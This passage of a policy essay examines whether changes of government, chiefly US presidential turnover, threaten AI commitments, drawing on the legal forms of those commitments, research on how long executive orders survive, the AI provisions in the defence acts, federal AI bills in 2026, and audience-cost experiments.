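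This reply is strongest where Congress can block the president or both parties want the same voters. Mattes acknowledges that Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris accord, the Iran nuclear deal, the Open Skies agreement on surveillance flights and the World Health Organization. In the same September 2023 interview, she expected continuity on trade whoever won the next election, but in April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country.

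One failed forecast is weak evidence, especially about trade, where Leeds and Mattes had already found that democracies tend to change policy. But the objection seems partly right. The historical average probably understates the risk that a new American president will reverse a predecessor's policy, especially when the president controls that policy alone and the public associates it with one party.

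### How far the results apply to AI

Many AI policies resemble UN votes in that the executive can change them quickly without a legislature. The UN results suggest that being easy to reverse does not make a policy likely to be reversed. But a UN vote rarely costs a company anything, and few voters notice it. A rule that delays the release of a new model or stops a company selling chips abroad has identifiable losers who can lobby the next government.

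In this respect, the stricter kinds of AI policy are closer to trade, the one area where new coalitions changed policy in democracies too. A ban on large training runs would affect the plans of some of the world's richest companies, and their rivals for political influence would also have views on it. A commitment to share test results with an allied government might attract as little attention as a UN vote. There is therefore no reason to expect a change of government to threaten the two commitments equally.

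Alliances are an encouraging precedent because they show that democracies can keep difficult promises through many elections. But they are a misleading guide to new AI commitments, because an old alliance has officers who have trained with their foreign counterparts, officials who have built careers on it and legislators who have defended it for years. NATO was 67 years old when Trump first took office, while the 2023 AI order was fifteen months old when he revoked it. An AI testing office might gain similar defenders as companies come to rely on its results, but only if it survives its first few changes of government.

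Because AI is a new issue, the coding of leaders' support coalitions is also less useful for predicting AI policy. A change of coalition predicts a change of policy because the new leader's backers want something different. On a new issue, they may not yet know what they want, or may disagree among themselves. Presidents from opposing parties could therefore have similar AI policies, and presidents from the same party could have very different ones if only one of them relied on technology companies for support.

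Most of the evidence so far concerns existing cooperation, often between friendly countries. The most ambitious AI proposals call for agreements between rivals, which a new government may make easier to reach. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* finds, using the CHISOLS data, that long-running hostility between two states was much more likely to end when one of them changed its support coalition. A new leader's willingness to abandon a predecessor's policy endangers existing AI agreements, but it could also lead to a new one if the predecessor had refused to negotiate.

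## How easily each legal form can be undone

How a new president can drop an AI commitment depends on its legal form. Most American AI policy can be dropped, and a signature may be enough, but the argument from turnover relies on this being possible for every commitment. Treaties are the hardest form to create, but at least one other form is harder to end.

### From a speech to a treaty

| Form | Who can end it | Procedure | How soon |
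|---|---|---|---|
| Political statement | The president | None | The same day |
| Executive order | The president | A new order | The same day, though agencies may need longer to undo what they did under it |
| Agency regulation | The agency, or Congress with the president | Public notice, comments and a reasoned decision | Often a year or more |
| Executive agreement | In practice, the president | Notice under the agreement's exit clause | Whatever the clause requires |
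| Statute | Congress with the president, or two-thirds of both houses without one | A new statute | Months at best |
| Treaty | In practice, the president, though Congress's role is in dispute | Notice under the treaty's exit clause | Often six months to a year |

An agency regulation lasts longer than an executive order mainly because of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency that wants to repeal a rule must generally publish its proposal, invite comments and explain its decision, and courts can reject the explanation as arbitrary. The Supreme Court did so in 1983, after the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars.

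A new government can undo some rules without going through the usual rulemaking procedure. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel rules that the previous administration finished in its last months, with simple majorities and the president's signature. Export controls, which include the limits on selling AI chips abroad, are largely exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, so a new government can rescind them quickly.

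A statute offers more protection because undoing it requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and usually the president. But every newly elected president since Bill Clinton in 1993 has taken office with his party controlling both houses, though only barely in George W. Bush's case. During a change of president, a statute's main protection is therefore often the Senate's filibuster rule, under which most bills need 60 of 100 votes to proceed. A simple majority of senators could abolish that rule.

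### Whether a president can leave a treaty alone

The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. When President Jimmy Carter decided to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, in 1979 without deciding who was right. Four justices considered it a question for politicians. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it too early for a ruling because Congress had not formally confronted the president.

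Presidents have since acted as if the power to withdraw from treaties were theirs. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew it from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Each withdrawal took effect six months after formal notice.

Congress has tried to restrict the president's power to leave treaties. A 2019 defence act required the president to give Congress 120 days' warning before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration did not wait, and the Justice Department later called the requirement unconstitutional. A December 2023 defence act forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but it is unsettled whether a president would have to obey it.

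A president might need the votes of 67 senators to join an AI treaty, but a successor might be able to withdraw without a Senate vote. Any statute that Congress passed to carry out the treaty would be harder to undo. For example, if the treaty committed the United States to inspections of its data centres and a statute required companies to admit inspectors, that requirement could remain law after the president withdrew from the treaty, although the foreign inspectors would probably have left by then.

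### The Iran and Paris exits

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Nobody signed the document, and the State Department described it as a set of political commitments. President Trump announced the American exit on 8 May 2018. There was no notice period, and the US had restored its main sanctions by early November.

Existing law made the Iran nuclear deal easier to undo. Congress had written many of the sanctions on Iran into law, and President Barack Obama had suspended them with waivers that needed regular renewal. To restore those sanctions, President Donald Trump only had to stop renewing the waivers. An AI commitment that relies on waiving an existing law, such as a promise to let an ally buy restricted chips, would have the same weakness.

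The Paris climate agreement was harder to undo. Obama joined it as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote, but a country cannot give notice of withdrawal in its first three years as a member, and the withdrawal takes effect no sooner than a year after notice. Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, but it did not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was a member again 30 days later.

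Trump's second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took only a year. The three-year bar on giving notice of withdrawal had restarted when the United States rejoined in February 2021, and had expired by the time he returned to office. Such a bar protects an agreement only in the first years after a country joins.

Even in 2017, the clause protected the commitment less than the dates suggest. Under the agreement, each country sets its own emissions target and has no legal duty to meet it. When Trump announced the exit, he said the United States would immediately stop carrying out the agreement's non-binding parts. The commitment formally remained in place for over three years, but whatever was still carried out depended on other laws, state governments and companies.

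Finke's proposed AI agreement would allow a much faster exit than the Paris terms because it would require only four months' notice. A president who gave notice on inauguration day, 20 January, could withdraw the United States by 20 May. Under the Paris terms, an agreement that came into force in July 2029 would bind the United States until at least July 2033, six months into the next presidential term.

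### How long executive orders last

Most federal AI policy has taken the form of executive action, so the survival of executive orders in general is a useful guide. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, used survival analysis to study the orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. This method estimates how different conditions raise or lower the risk of an event, in this case revocation, over time.

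Thrower's theory considers both the fixed features of an order and the later political climate. An order should be more likely to be undone when the sitting president disagrees with the one who signed it. It should be safer if the president who signed it faced a Congress controlled by the opposing party, because such orders tend to be more moderate and give later presidents less to object to. The results supported the theory.

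*Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky's article in the *Journal of Public Policy*, corrected Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021. Presidents had revoked about 25 per cent of the roughly 6,500 orders. On average, an order had an 11 per cent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the opposing party, and about 3 points higher if the order was signed under unified party control. These effects are large compared with the average, but more than four in five orders would still survive one change of party.

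Counts of revoked executive orders can overstate how much policy changed. In 1986, President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12553, which revoked over 360 earlier orders and accounts for about 23 per cent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House called these orders obsolete or inactive. Reagan was promoting deregulation at the time, and the record number of revocations made the news, but it hardly changed what the government did.

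Reagan's 1986 order revoked many earlier orders at once, which makes reversal look more common than it was. Without it, the share of orders that presidents revoked falls from about 25 per cent to about 19 per cent. The survival analysis also assumes that each revocation is a separate event, but Reagan in effect made one decision. Thrower's main effects weaken when the 1986 order is left out.

Lowande and Poznansky found other problems in the original data, including 65 orders credited to the wrong revoking president. Correcting these left Thrower's main results much the same. However, most of the estimated effects could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero, depending on which other factors the model included. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most consistent across these models, and disagreement is also the factor that matters most to the argument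 from turnover.

An average over eight decades understates the risk to a prominent AI order, because much of the collection consists of routine orders that no successor would bother to revoke. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. Trump's 78 first-day revocations in 2025 are not strictly comparable, because they include memoranda. Even so, the recent risk to a rival party's signature policies is clearly higher than 11 per cent.

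### Effects that outlive the order

Revoking an order does not always undo what it did. Lowande and Poznansky separated orders that release, move, alter or assign government property or staff from other orders, because their effects are hard to reverse. A successor cannot easily reclaim land the government has sold, or make published information secret again. Presidents later revoked 21 per cent of these orders and 30 per cent of the rest.

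A successor who revokes an order may be unable to undo its effects. In 2015 Obama recalled certain surplus military equipment from local police forces, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles. The police returned it within six months, and the Defense Department destroyed much of it. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but the equipment was gone, and the revocation had no practical effect on what the police received.

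An AI pause would leave little behind once it ended. A company that has stopped a training run can start it again, and an agency that stops requiring test results keeps only those it already has. Lowande and Poznansky class most task forces, delegations of authority and requests for recommendations as reversible, and Biden's 2023 AI order consisted largely of instructions to agencies to write guidance, study problems and collect reports. The AI decisions a successor cannot reverse are mostly releases. Once the government has let chips go abroad or published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), a new president cannot recall them with an order.

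Executive action can make openness permanent more easily than it can make restraint permanent. There are exceptions, such as destroying data centres, which would slow a successor who wanted to race. These are drastic, and a president would probably need Congress to fund them.

### Whether form or popularity makes a promise last

Statutes may last longer than orders only because a policy needs broad support to become a statute. If so, writing an unpopular AI policy into law would not make it last longer.

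Suppose that popular promises survive 80 per cent of the time and unpopular ones 40 per cent, whatever their legal form. If 90 per cent of statutes are popular but only 30 per cent of orders are, 76 per cent of statutes will survive and 52 per cent of orders. The difference in popularity explains the whole 24-point gap between the two legal forms.

The Iran deal fits this explanation. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told Congress that the administration had not sought a treaty because the Senate could no longer pass one. The deal took a weak legal form because it had little support, and either the form or the lack of support could explain why it ended.

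The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, is better evidence that legal form matters. It passed in 2010 without a single Republican vote. In 2017 Trump and Republican majorities in both houses wanted to repeal it, but their last attempt that summer failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. If the law had been an executive order, Trump could have revoked it on his first day. The law survived, but later that year he and Congress removed its penalty for going without insurance.

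By 2017, millions of people had insurance through the Affordable Care Act and did not want to lose it. The law had helped create the support that saved it from repeal. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a formal study of presidential power and interest groups, describes how an executive order can also build its own support. A group too weak to get a statute through Congress may gain from a sympathetic president's order, and opposition may then soften. An order on AI testing could win defenders in the same way, but Biden's order lasted only fifteen months, which was probably too short.

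Legal form itself seems to affect whether a promise lasts, because it determines how many people must agree to end it. An unadjusted comparison of statutes with orders will exaggerate this effect.

### AI in the defence acts

Congress has put some AI commitments into statute, mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the act as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, and counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the version for fiscal year 2026.

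Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, which became law on 23 December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, these include "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the section is part of a statute, Trump could not revoke it as he revoked the AI order four weeks later. But it is a statement of policy that uses "should" where a prohibition would use "shall not", and it provides no penalty.

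Congress was considering a firmer rule in 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft of the fiscal 2027 act that would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not its use in helping to choose targets. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the draft in June with Republican support, but the House version was much less specific, and Liang considered final passage uncertain.

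Autonomous weapons show how a statute can surround a promise without securing it. The promise is in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, three successive defence acts have dealt with the directive:

- The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing it.
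- The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons approved under it.
- The fiscal 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days when the Pentagon waives it.

These provisions give Congress the right to be told when the Pentagon changes the directive, but they do not prevent the change. Having to report it may embarrass an administration. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to write a new version. The Senate draft would go further than the existing provisions by putting the directive's review process into law.

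Many of the statutory duties also have an end date.

| Body created by the fiscal 2026 act | Main task | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Report on policy for advanced AI by 31 January 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| Task force on sandboxes (isolated systems for trying out AI) | Coordinate their use across the Pentagon | 1 January 2030 |
| Team for assessing AI models | Assess major AI systems in use by 1 January 2028 | 31 December 2030 |

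The steering committee, which has the broadest task, will close more than a year before the next president takes office. It could become inactive earlier through neglect, which, unlike repealing the statute, does not require an act of Congress. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. At the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, although the deadline was 1 April.

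### The three federal bills of December 2026

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating models, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

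| Proposal | Sponsors | Who evaluates models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability and possible limits on the pace of development |

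Any of these would be much harder to revoke than the 2023 order. It is less clear how much of a safety commitment each would fix in law, because much would depend on officials the president appoints. If officials have the power to block dangerous models, an administration that dislikes regulation can choose not to use it. Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, a company could not release an advanced model without approval. A reluctant administration could still approve every model, but it would have to make each decision and would be easier to blame if a model caused harm.

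The most ambitious provision is in the SAFE AI Act, which would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of their models. The center could also require a level of human oversight that Hashim and colleagues think would amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The act would permit these limits but not require them. If the United States promised another country that it would slow down, the president could use the act to keep that promise, but a successor could lift the limits without asking Congress.

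Other parts of the draft depend less on who is president. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Injured parties would not need the administration's help if they could sue on their own. State laws could also stay in force through a change of president. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would instead have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects, leaving more to whoever runs the federal regulator.

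A new administration can also more easily shrink or merge a regulator if Congress has not specified its duties, leadership and funding. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the July bill, argues that the bill does little to establish the office that would implement it.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. This will probably happen to most of the outgoing Congress's AI bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

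The new majorities will choose which bills get hearings and votes, and can summon officials and company executives to testify. They can also add AI provisions to the annual defence act, which presidents are reluctant to veto. But they cannot revoke an executive order or create a regulator by themselves. Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Because of the Senate filibuster, most bills will also need Republican votes to reach him.

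These obstacles make a strong AI law less likely to pass, but they would also help it last if it did. It would probably need support from both parties, so a successor of either party would have less reason to repeal it. Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a formal Republican sponsor, and so far it has just one.

The act's timetable is another difficulty, because most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If Trump signed it after 20 July 2027, most of the measures would begin under the next president, who would appoint the officials who carry them out.

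## Who punishes a government that breaks its predecessor's promise

A president who can leave an AI agreement with a signature may still hesitate if leaving would lose votes at home or cooperation abroad. Those who argue that turnover weakens AI commitments assume that a new government would lose little of either. Political scientists have studied these penalties for decades, but mostly for leaders who break their own promises. Voters and foreign governments may punish a successor less for breaking a promise that someone else made.

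### How a public promise binds the leader who makes it

An audience cost is the penalty a leader faces, at home or abroad, for publicly promising something and then not doing it. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) uses the idea to explain how countries in a military crisis convince each other they are serious. In Fearon's model, two leaders decide at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who would be punished heavily for retreating has less reason to bluff, so the opponent can take the escalation seriously. Fearon concluded that democracies should be better than autocracies at showing their intentions, because their leaders face stronger audiences at home.

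In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) later distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will face only if they fail to follow through, as with a public pledge to limit AI training. They sink costs when they spend money at the outset, for example by mobilising troops or by building an inspection centre before the other side has signed anything. Sunk costs do little to reassure a rival about the next government, because they show what the old government wanted, and the new one cannot recover the money by keeping the promise.

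Under the logic of tied hands, a government keeps a promise as long as what it would lose by breaking it, *a*, is at least as large as what it would gain, *g*.

### How much of the cost passes to a successor

Let *s* be the share of the cost that carries over to a new government. At 0 the successor can break the promise for free, and at 1 the successor would pay as much as the leader who made it. The successor keeps the promise only if

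*s* × *a* ≥ *g*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty for breaking the promise, *a*, is 10 and the gain from breaking it, *g*, is 6. The original leader keeps the promise because the penalty exceeds the gain. If half the penalty carries over, the successor would face a penalty of only 5 and therefore breaks the promise. The successor would keep it only if *s*, the share of the penalty that carries over, were at least 0.6.

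A successor may also have campaigned against the promise, so that keeping it would break a newer promise to the successor's own voters. If breaking the newer promise would cost the successor 3, the inherited cost has to reach 9 before the successor prefers to keep the older one, and *s* has to be at least 0.9. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so Trump would have broken his word to his supporters by keeping it.

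Turnover also weakens Fearon's case for democracies. Suppose an elected leader would face an audience cost of 10 for breaking a promise, an autocrat would face 7, and either would gain 6. Both would keep the promise. If an election then brings in a new leader who would face only half the original cost, that leader would break the promise, because 5 is less than 6, while the autocrat, still in office, would keep it. Autocrats may not even face lower audience costs. Jessica Weeks's *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), a statistical study of military disputes, found that democracies were no better at generating these costs than most autocracies, where members of the elite can often punish a leader too.

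### Experiments on broken threats and broken promises

The size of *a* is hard to estimate from historical records. Leaders who expect voters to punish an empty threat will avoid making one, so the records will contain few cases of punishment. Some scholars doubted that voters punish empty threats at all, since voters might accept bluffing as a sensible tactic or care only about how a crisis ended.

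Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided the problem by running experiments inside opinion surveys. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) describes one with a representative sample of 1,127 American adults. They all read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour and succeeded. In one version the US president stayed out, and in the other he threatened to use force but then did nothing. When the president stayed out, 33 per cent disapproved of how he had handled the crisis, compared with 49 per cent when he made the empty threat. Tomz measures the audience cost as this difference of 16 percentage points.

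Audience costs can only restrain politicians who expect them. In 2006 Tomz and three students put a similar story about a British prime minister to 47 members of parliament. Among those who read about an empty threat, 59 per cent thought most voters would disapprove, compared with 15 per cent of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. With so few participants, the 44-point gap is very uncertain, and Tomz estimates that it lies between 19 and 66 points.

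The team also asked MPs whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down. Only 46 per cent chose the democratic leader, and 32 per cent chose the dictator. One reason MPs gave for choosing the dictator was that a dictator takes all the blame, whereas a democratic leader can shift some of it to other politicians. This should particularly help a new president, who can blame the predecessor for signing a bad deal.

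Tomz tested threats, but a government that agrees to limit AI is promising to hold back. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues compared both kinds of commitment with 2,226 online respondents in the United States. They used much the same invasion story as Tomz and varied what the president first said, what he then did, and whether he cited new information to explain a change of course. The table gives the share of respondents who approved.

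| What the president did | His words matched | He broke his word | He broke his word and cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept troops at home | 51% | 29% | 65% |
| Sent troops | 53% | 41% | 51% |

The action is the same across each row, so the gap between the first two columns should reflect reactions to the president going back on his word, not views about the war. The president lost 22 points for failing to carry out a threat and 12 for sending troops after promising to stay out. People's worries about whether other countries would believe future American promises accounted for a good part of both losses.

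The excuse made a large difference. A president who said that new information had changed the country's interests, and that military experts agreed, lost almost no approval by breaking a promise to stay out. A president who withdrew a threat for the same reasons was more popular than one who promised to stay out and did. An earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz, from which Levy and colleagues borrowed the excuse, had a similar result. Approval was 39 per cent for a president who backed down citing new information and 33 per cent for one who never got involved, though that gap could have been due to chance.

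Excuses of this kind will be easy to find in AI policy. New models appear every few months, each with test results that a government could read as a reason to tighten a limit or drop it. A new president also brings new advisers, who may give different advice from their predecessors. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues found that expert backing reduced the penalty even without new intelligence.

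The 12-point penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is less well established than the penalty for empty threats. Quek (2017) also found that people punish a leader who violates a commitment to peace, but Takei and Paolino (2023) found no such penalty when they repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues. Takei (2025) concluded from a later survey experiment that audience costs can make promises of restraint believable, as Patell and Guest report.

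Patell and Guest themselves doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it. The experiment by Levy and colleagues cannot settle the question, because the president in their scenario told the public that the country would stay out of a war but made no deal with a rival.

### Voters who dislike the promise itself

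Voters may care less about whether a president kept a promise than whether they wanted the promised policy. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) tried to separate these reactions by surveying about 3,500 people in the United States. Respondents read about an American company losing sales of metal brackets to a cheaper European rival, and a president who responded by restricting imports. Some also read that the restrictions would violate free trade agreements with Europe and that Europe would sue. Chaudoin later asked respondents what they thought of free trade in general.

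| Opinion of free trade | Approved, no objection given | Approved, told of the broken agreements | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 68.8% | 58.0% | −10.8 |
| In favour | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |
| Against | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |

People with a settled view of free trade barely reacted to the news of a broken agreement, and their reactions could have been due to chance. Support for the president fell more among those with no opinion, but the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among opponents of free trade, almost nine in ten still supported the president after learning that he had broken an agreement. Chaudoin concluded that past commitments constrain a leader less than the public's preferences do.

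An inherited AI agreement is vulnerable because the voters who elected the new president may include many who opposed it all along, and they are the least likely to mind when it ends. More of the punishment could come from voters without firm views on AI, if they hear about the breach.

Chaudoin's experiment is somewhat encouraging because it is closer to the case of an inherited promise than the invasion stories are. He presented the trade agreements as commitments of the United States and did not say that the president in the story had signed them. Approval still fell by almost 11 points. Voters may therefore hold a president to agreements the country made earlier, in which case *s* is well above zero.

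However, the fall probably overstates the effect, because approval also fell by about 4 points among people who read only a vague objection that the restrictions would do more harm than good. Hearing any argument against a policy seems to make it a little less popular.

Chaudoin then tested different objections on about 500 more people. Some read that the United States would be "going back on our word", some that Europe would retaliate, and some that a court would find the restrictions illegal. Each objection lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, but only the effects of retaliation and illegality were statistically significant. Breaking an AI agreement would also risk retaliation, since the other side could restart its own programme. Voters might object to that risk even if they did not care about the promise itself.

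Party loyalty could protect a president further, but the evidence is mixed. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a 2019 article by Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, tested whether Republicans would excuse Trump for threatening another country and backing down. Republicans and Democrats punished him about equally. But in that experiment Trump broke his own word, and a president who breaks a political opponent's agreement gives supporters a reason to approve. None of the experiments described here replaces the leader between the promise and the breach, so they cannot directly estimate *s*.

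An audience cost is only one factor in what a president will do. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that a president who has made a threat must either back down or fight, so they measured approval after each possible outcome, including successful and unsuccessful wars. A president who inherits an AI agreement must similarly weigh the consequences of breaking it against those of keeping it. If voters believe that the agreement is letting a rival catch up or holding back the economy, leaving could be more popular even though some of them dislike a broken promise.

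### What happened in real crises

Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in real crises found few. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. *Audience Costs* (Marc Trachtenberg, 2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and also found little sign that audience costs had mattered much.

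Snyder and Borghard give four reasons, and most of them apply to AI promises too.

- Leaders like to keep their options open, so they usually word threats vaguely. An AI pledge to develop models "responsibly" would be just as hard to catch anyone breaking.
- The public cares more about the results of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said.
- People care about their country's honour whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat. A leader can therefore lose support for appearing weak without having broken any promise.
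- Authoritarian governments do not understand a democratic leader's audience costs in the way the theory requires, so the costs cannot reassure or frighten them.

There is some contrary evidence on the last point. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 people in the United States to consider a threat from another country. The participants correctly perceived that its leader would be punished at home for backing down, and the country's type of government made no difference. But they were ordinary Americans, who may reason differently from officials in Beijing.

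The main reply to the historical critics comes from Kenneth Schultz, who argued in 2001 that the theory predicts the absence of audience costs. Leaders who fear punishment avoid making promises they may have to break, so historians see few broken promises and little punishment. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders avoid reckless bluffs mainly because such bluffs are bad policy. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart with the available evidence.

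Schultz's reply works less well after a change of government because it assumes that the same person decides whether to make a promise and whether to break it. A successor had no chance to avoid making the promise, so if voters punish leaders for breaking inherited commitments, the historical record should show it.

The American exit from the Iran nuclear deal was a good test of whether voters punish a leader for breaking a predecessor's promise. In a CNN poll taken days before Trump announced the exit in May 2018, 63 per cent of Americans wanted the country to stay in the deal. Yet Trump's approval rating in Gallup's weekly polls was a little over 40 per cent both before and after the announcement. Many other events influenced that rating, and one case cannot show that the penalty is zero. But if voters did penalise him, the effect was too small to stand out in these polls.

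Bearce and Cook (2015) note that scholars have extended audience-cost arguments from military crises to many other kinds of agreement, but that experiments on how citizens react have given mixed results. Overall, the evidence supports the fourth premise as it applies to domestic voters. They punish a president for breaking a personal promise, but less if there is a good excuse, and probably less still if someone else made the promise.

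### Punishing the leader and sparing the country

Foreign governments may remember an agreement longer than voters do. If a new leader breaks it, they can refuse to share technology, exclude the country from the next negotiation, or offer it worse terms. How much this deters the leader depends partly on whether the punishment is directed at the leader or at the whole country.

Smith and McGillivray (2005), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, modelled what happens when governments punish another country's leader rather than the country as a whole. In their model, two countries repeatedly choose how far to cooperate. Each is tempted to do less than it agreed, and neither can perfectly observe what the other does.

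1. If foreign governments catch a leader cheating, they refuse to cooperate with that leader again, but will cooperate with whoever comes next.

2. Citizens can therefore get cooperation back by replacing their leader. They do so if replacing the leader costs them less than the loss of cooperation.

3. A leader who is easy to replace would lose office by cheating, and so has a strong reason not to cheat.

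4. Other countries know this, and can safely make deeper agreements with such a leader.

Suppose cooperation is worth 5 to a country's citizens. If the burden of removing the leader is 1, because they only have to vote, they will do it. If the burden is 20, because they would have to risk a revolution, they will keep the leader and go without cooperation. According to this theory, elections make a country's promises more believable, the opposite of what the argument from turnover implies.

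The theory depends on voters wanting the cooperation to continue. If they elected a president who promised to leave an AI agreement, they may think they are better off without it and have no wish to replace the president to restore it. The threat of removal is also weaker against an American president in a second term, who cannot run again, though voters could still punish the president's party.

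Foreign governments would also have to decide whether a new leader who leaves an agreement has broken it. An exit clause, such as the four months' notice that Finke recommends for AI agreements, lets a successor withdraw legally. Other countries might resent the withdrawal but see no breach to punish.

McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, tested related ideas on trade between pairs of countries. Trade stayed relatively constant when a democracy changed leaders but typically declined when an autocracy did. But if trade had already fallen far below its historical level, a change of autocrat tended to restore it, while a change of democratic leader had a much weaker effect.

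This is what we would expect if foreigners deal with an autocracy largely through its ruler. Both good and bad relations would then depend on the ruler, and a new one could weaken the good relations or improve the bad ones. In a democracy, relations depend less on the leader, so a change of leader has less effect either way.

The finding is in tension with Leeds and Mattes's result that trade changed in democracies too when a leader with new backers took over. One possible explanation is that McGillivray and Smith looked at changes of leader in general, many of which leave the same party in power and would dilute the effect of the rest. Trade figures are also an indirect measure of trust between governments, because companies do most of the buying and selling and may keep trading while their countries' leaders quarrel.

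### When the country keeps the reputation

Other evidence suggests that foreigners judge the country at least as much as its leader. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, reports two survey experiments, one with an abstract scenario and one about a conflict between the United States and Iran. Participants relied heavily on a country's past behaviour to predict what it would do next. They also considered the leader's past behaviour, but gave it less weight. The leader's record mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision.

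If governments reason in the same way, the legal form of an AI promise affects whose reputation is at stake. When a president can make and withdraw a pledge alone, foreigners have reason to see it as that president's policy. They are more likely to see a promise as the country's own if Congress wrote it into law. A later president would then find it harder to dismiss the promise as a predecessor's, so breaking it would bring political damage on top of the legal obstacles.

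The country's record may be especially important for the United States because it is so powerful. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked Americans to imagine a dispute in which China made demands. They varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past when others gave in. Greater power made China's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. A history of restraint made the promises more believable. If AI increased the United States' power, it would face the same difficulty and would need a better record to remain as trustworthy as before.

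Libya's experience shows how a government's record can outlast the leaders who created it. In 2003, when George W. Bush was president, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to dismantle his nuclear programme after seeking assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. In 2011, under Barack Obama, the United States joined the military intervention that helped overthrow Gaddafi. Cebul and colleagues write that the United States "arguably" reneged.

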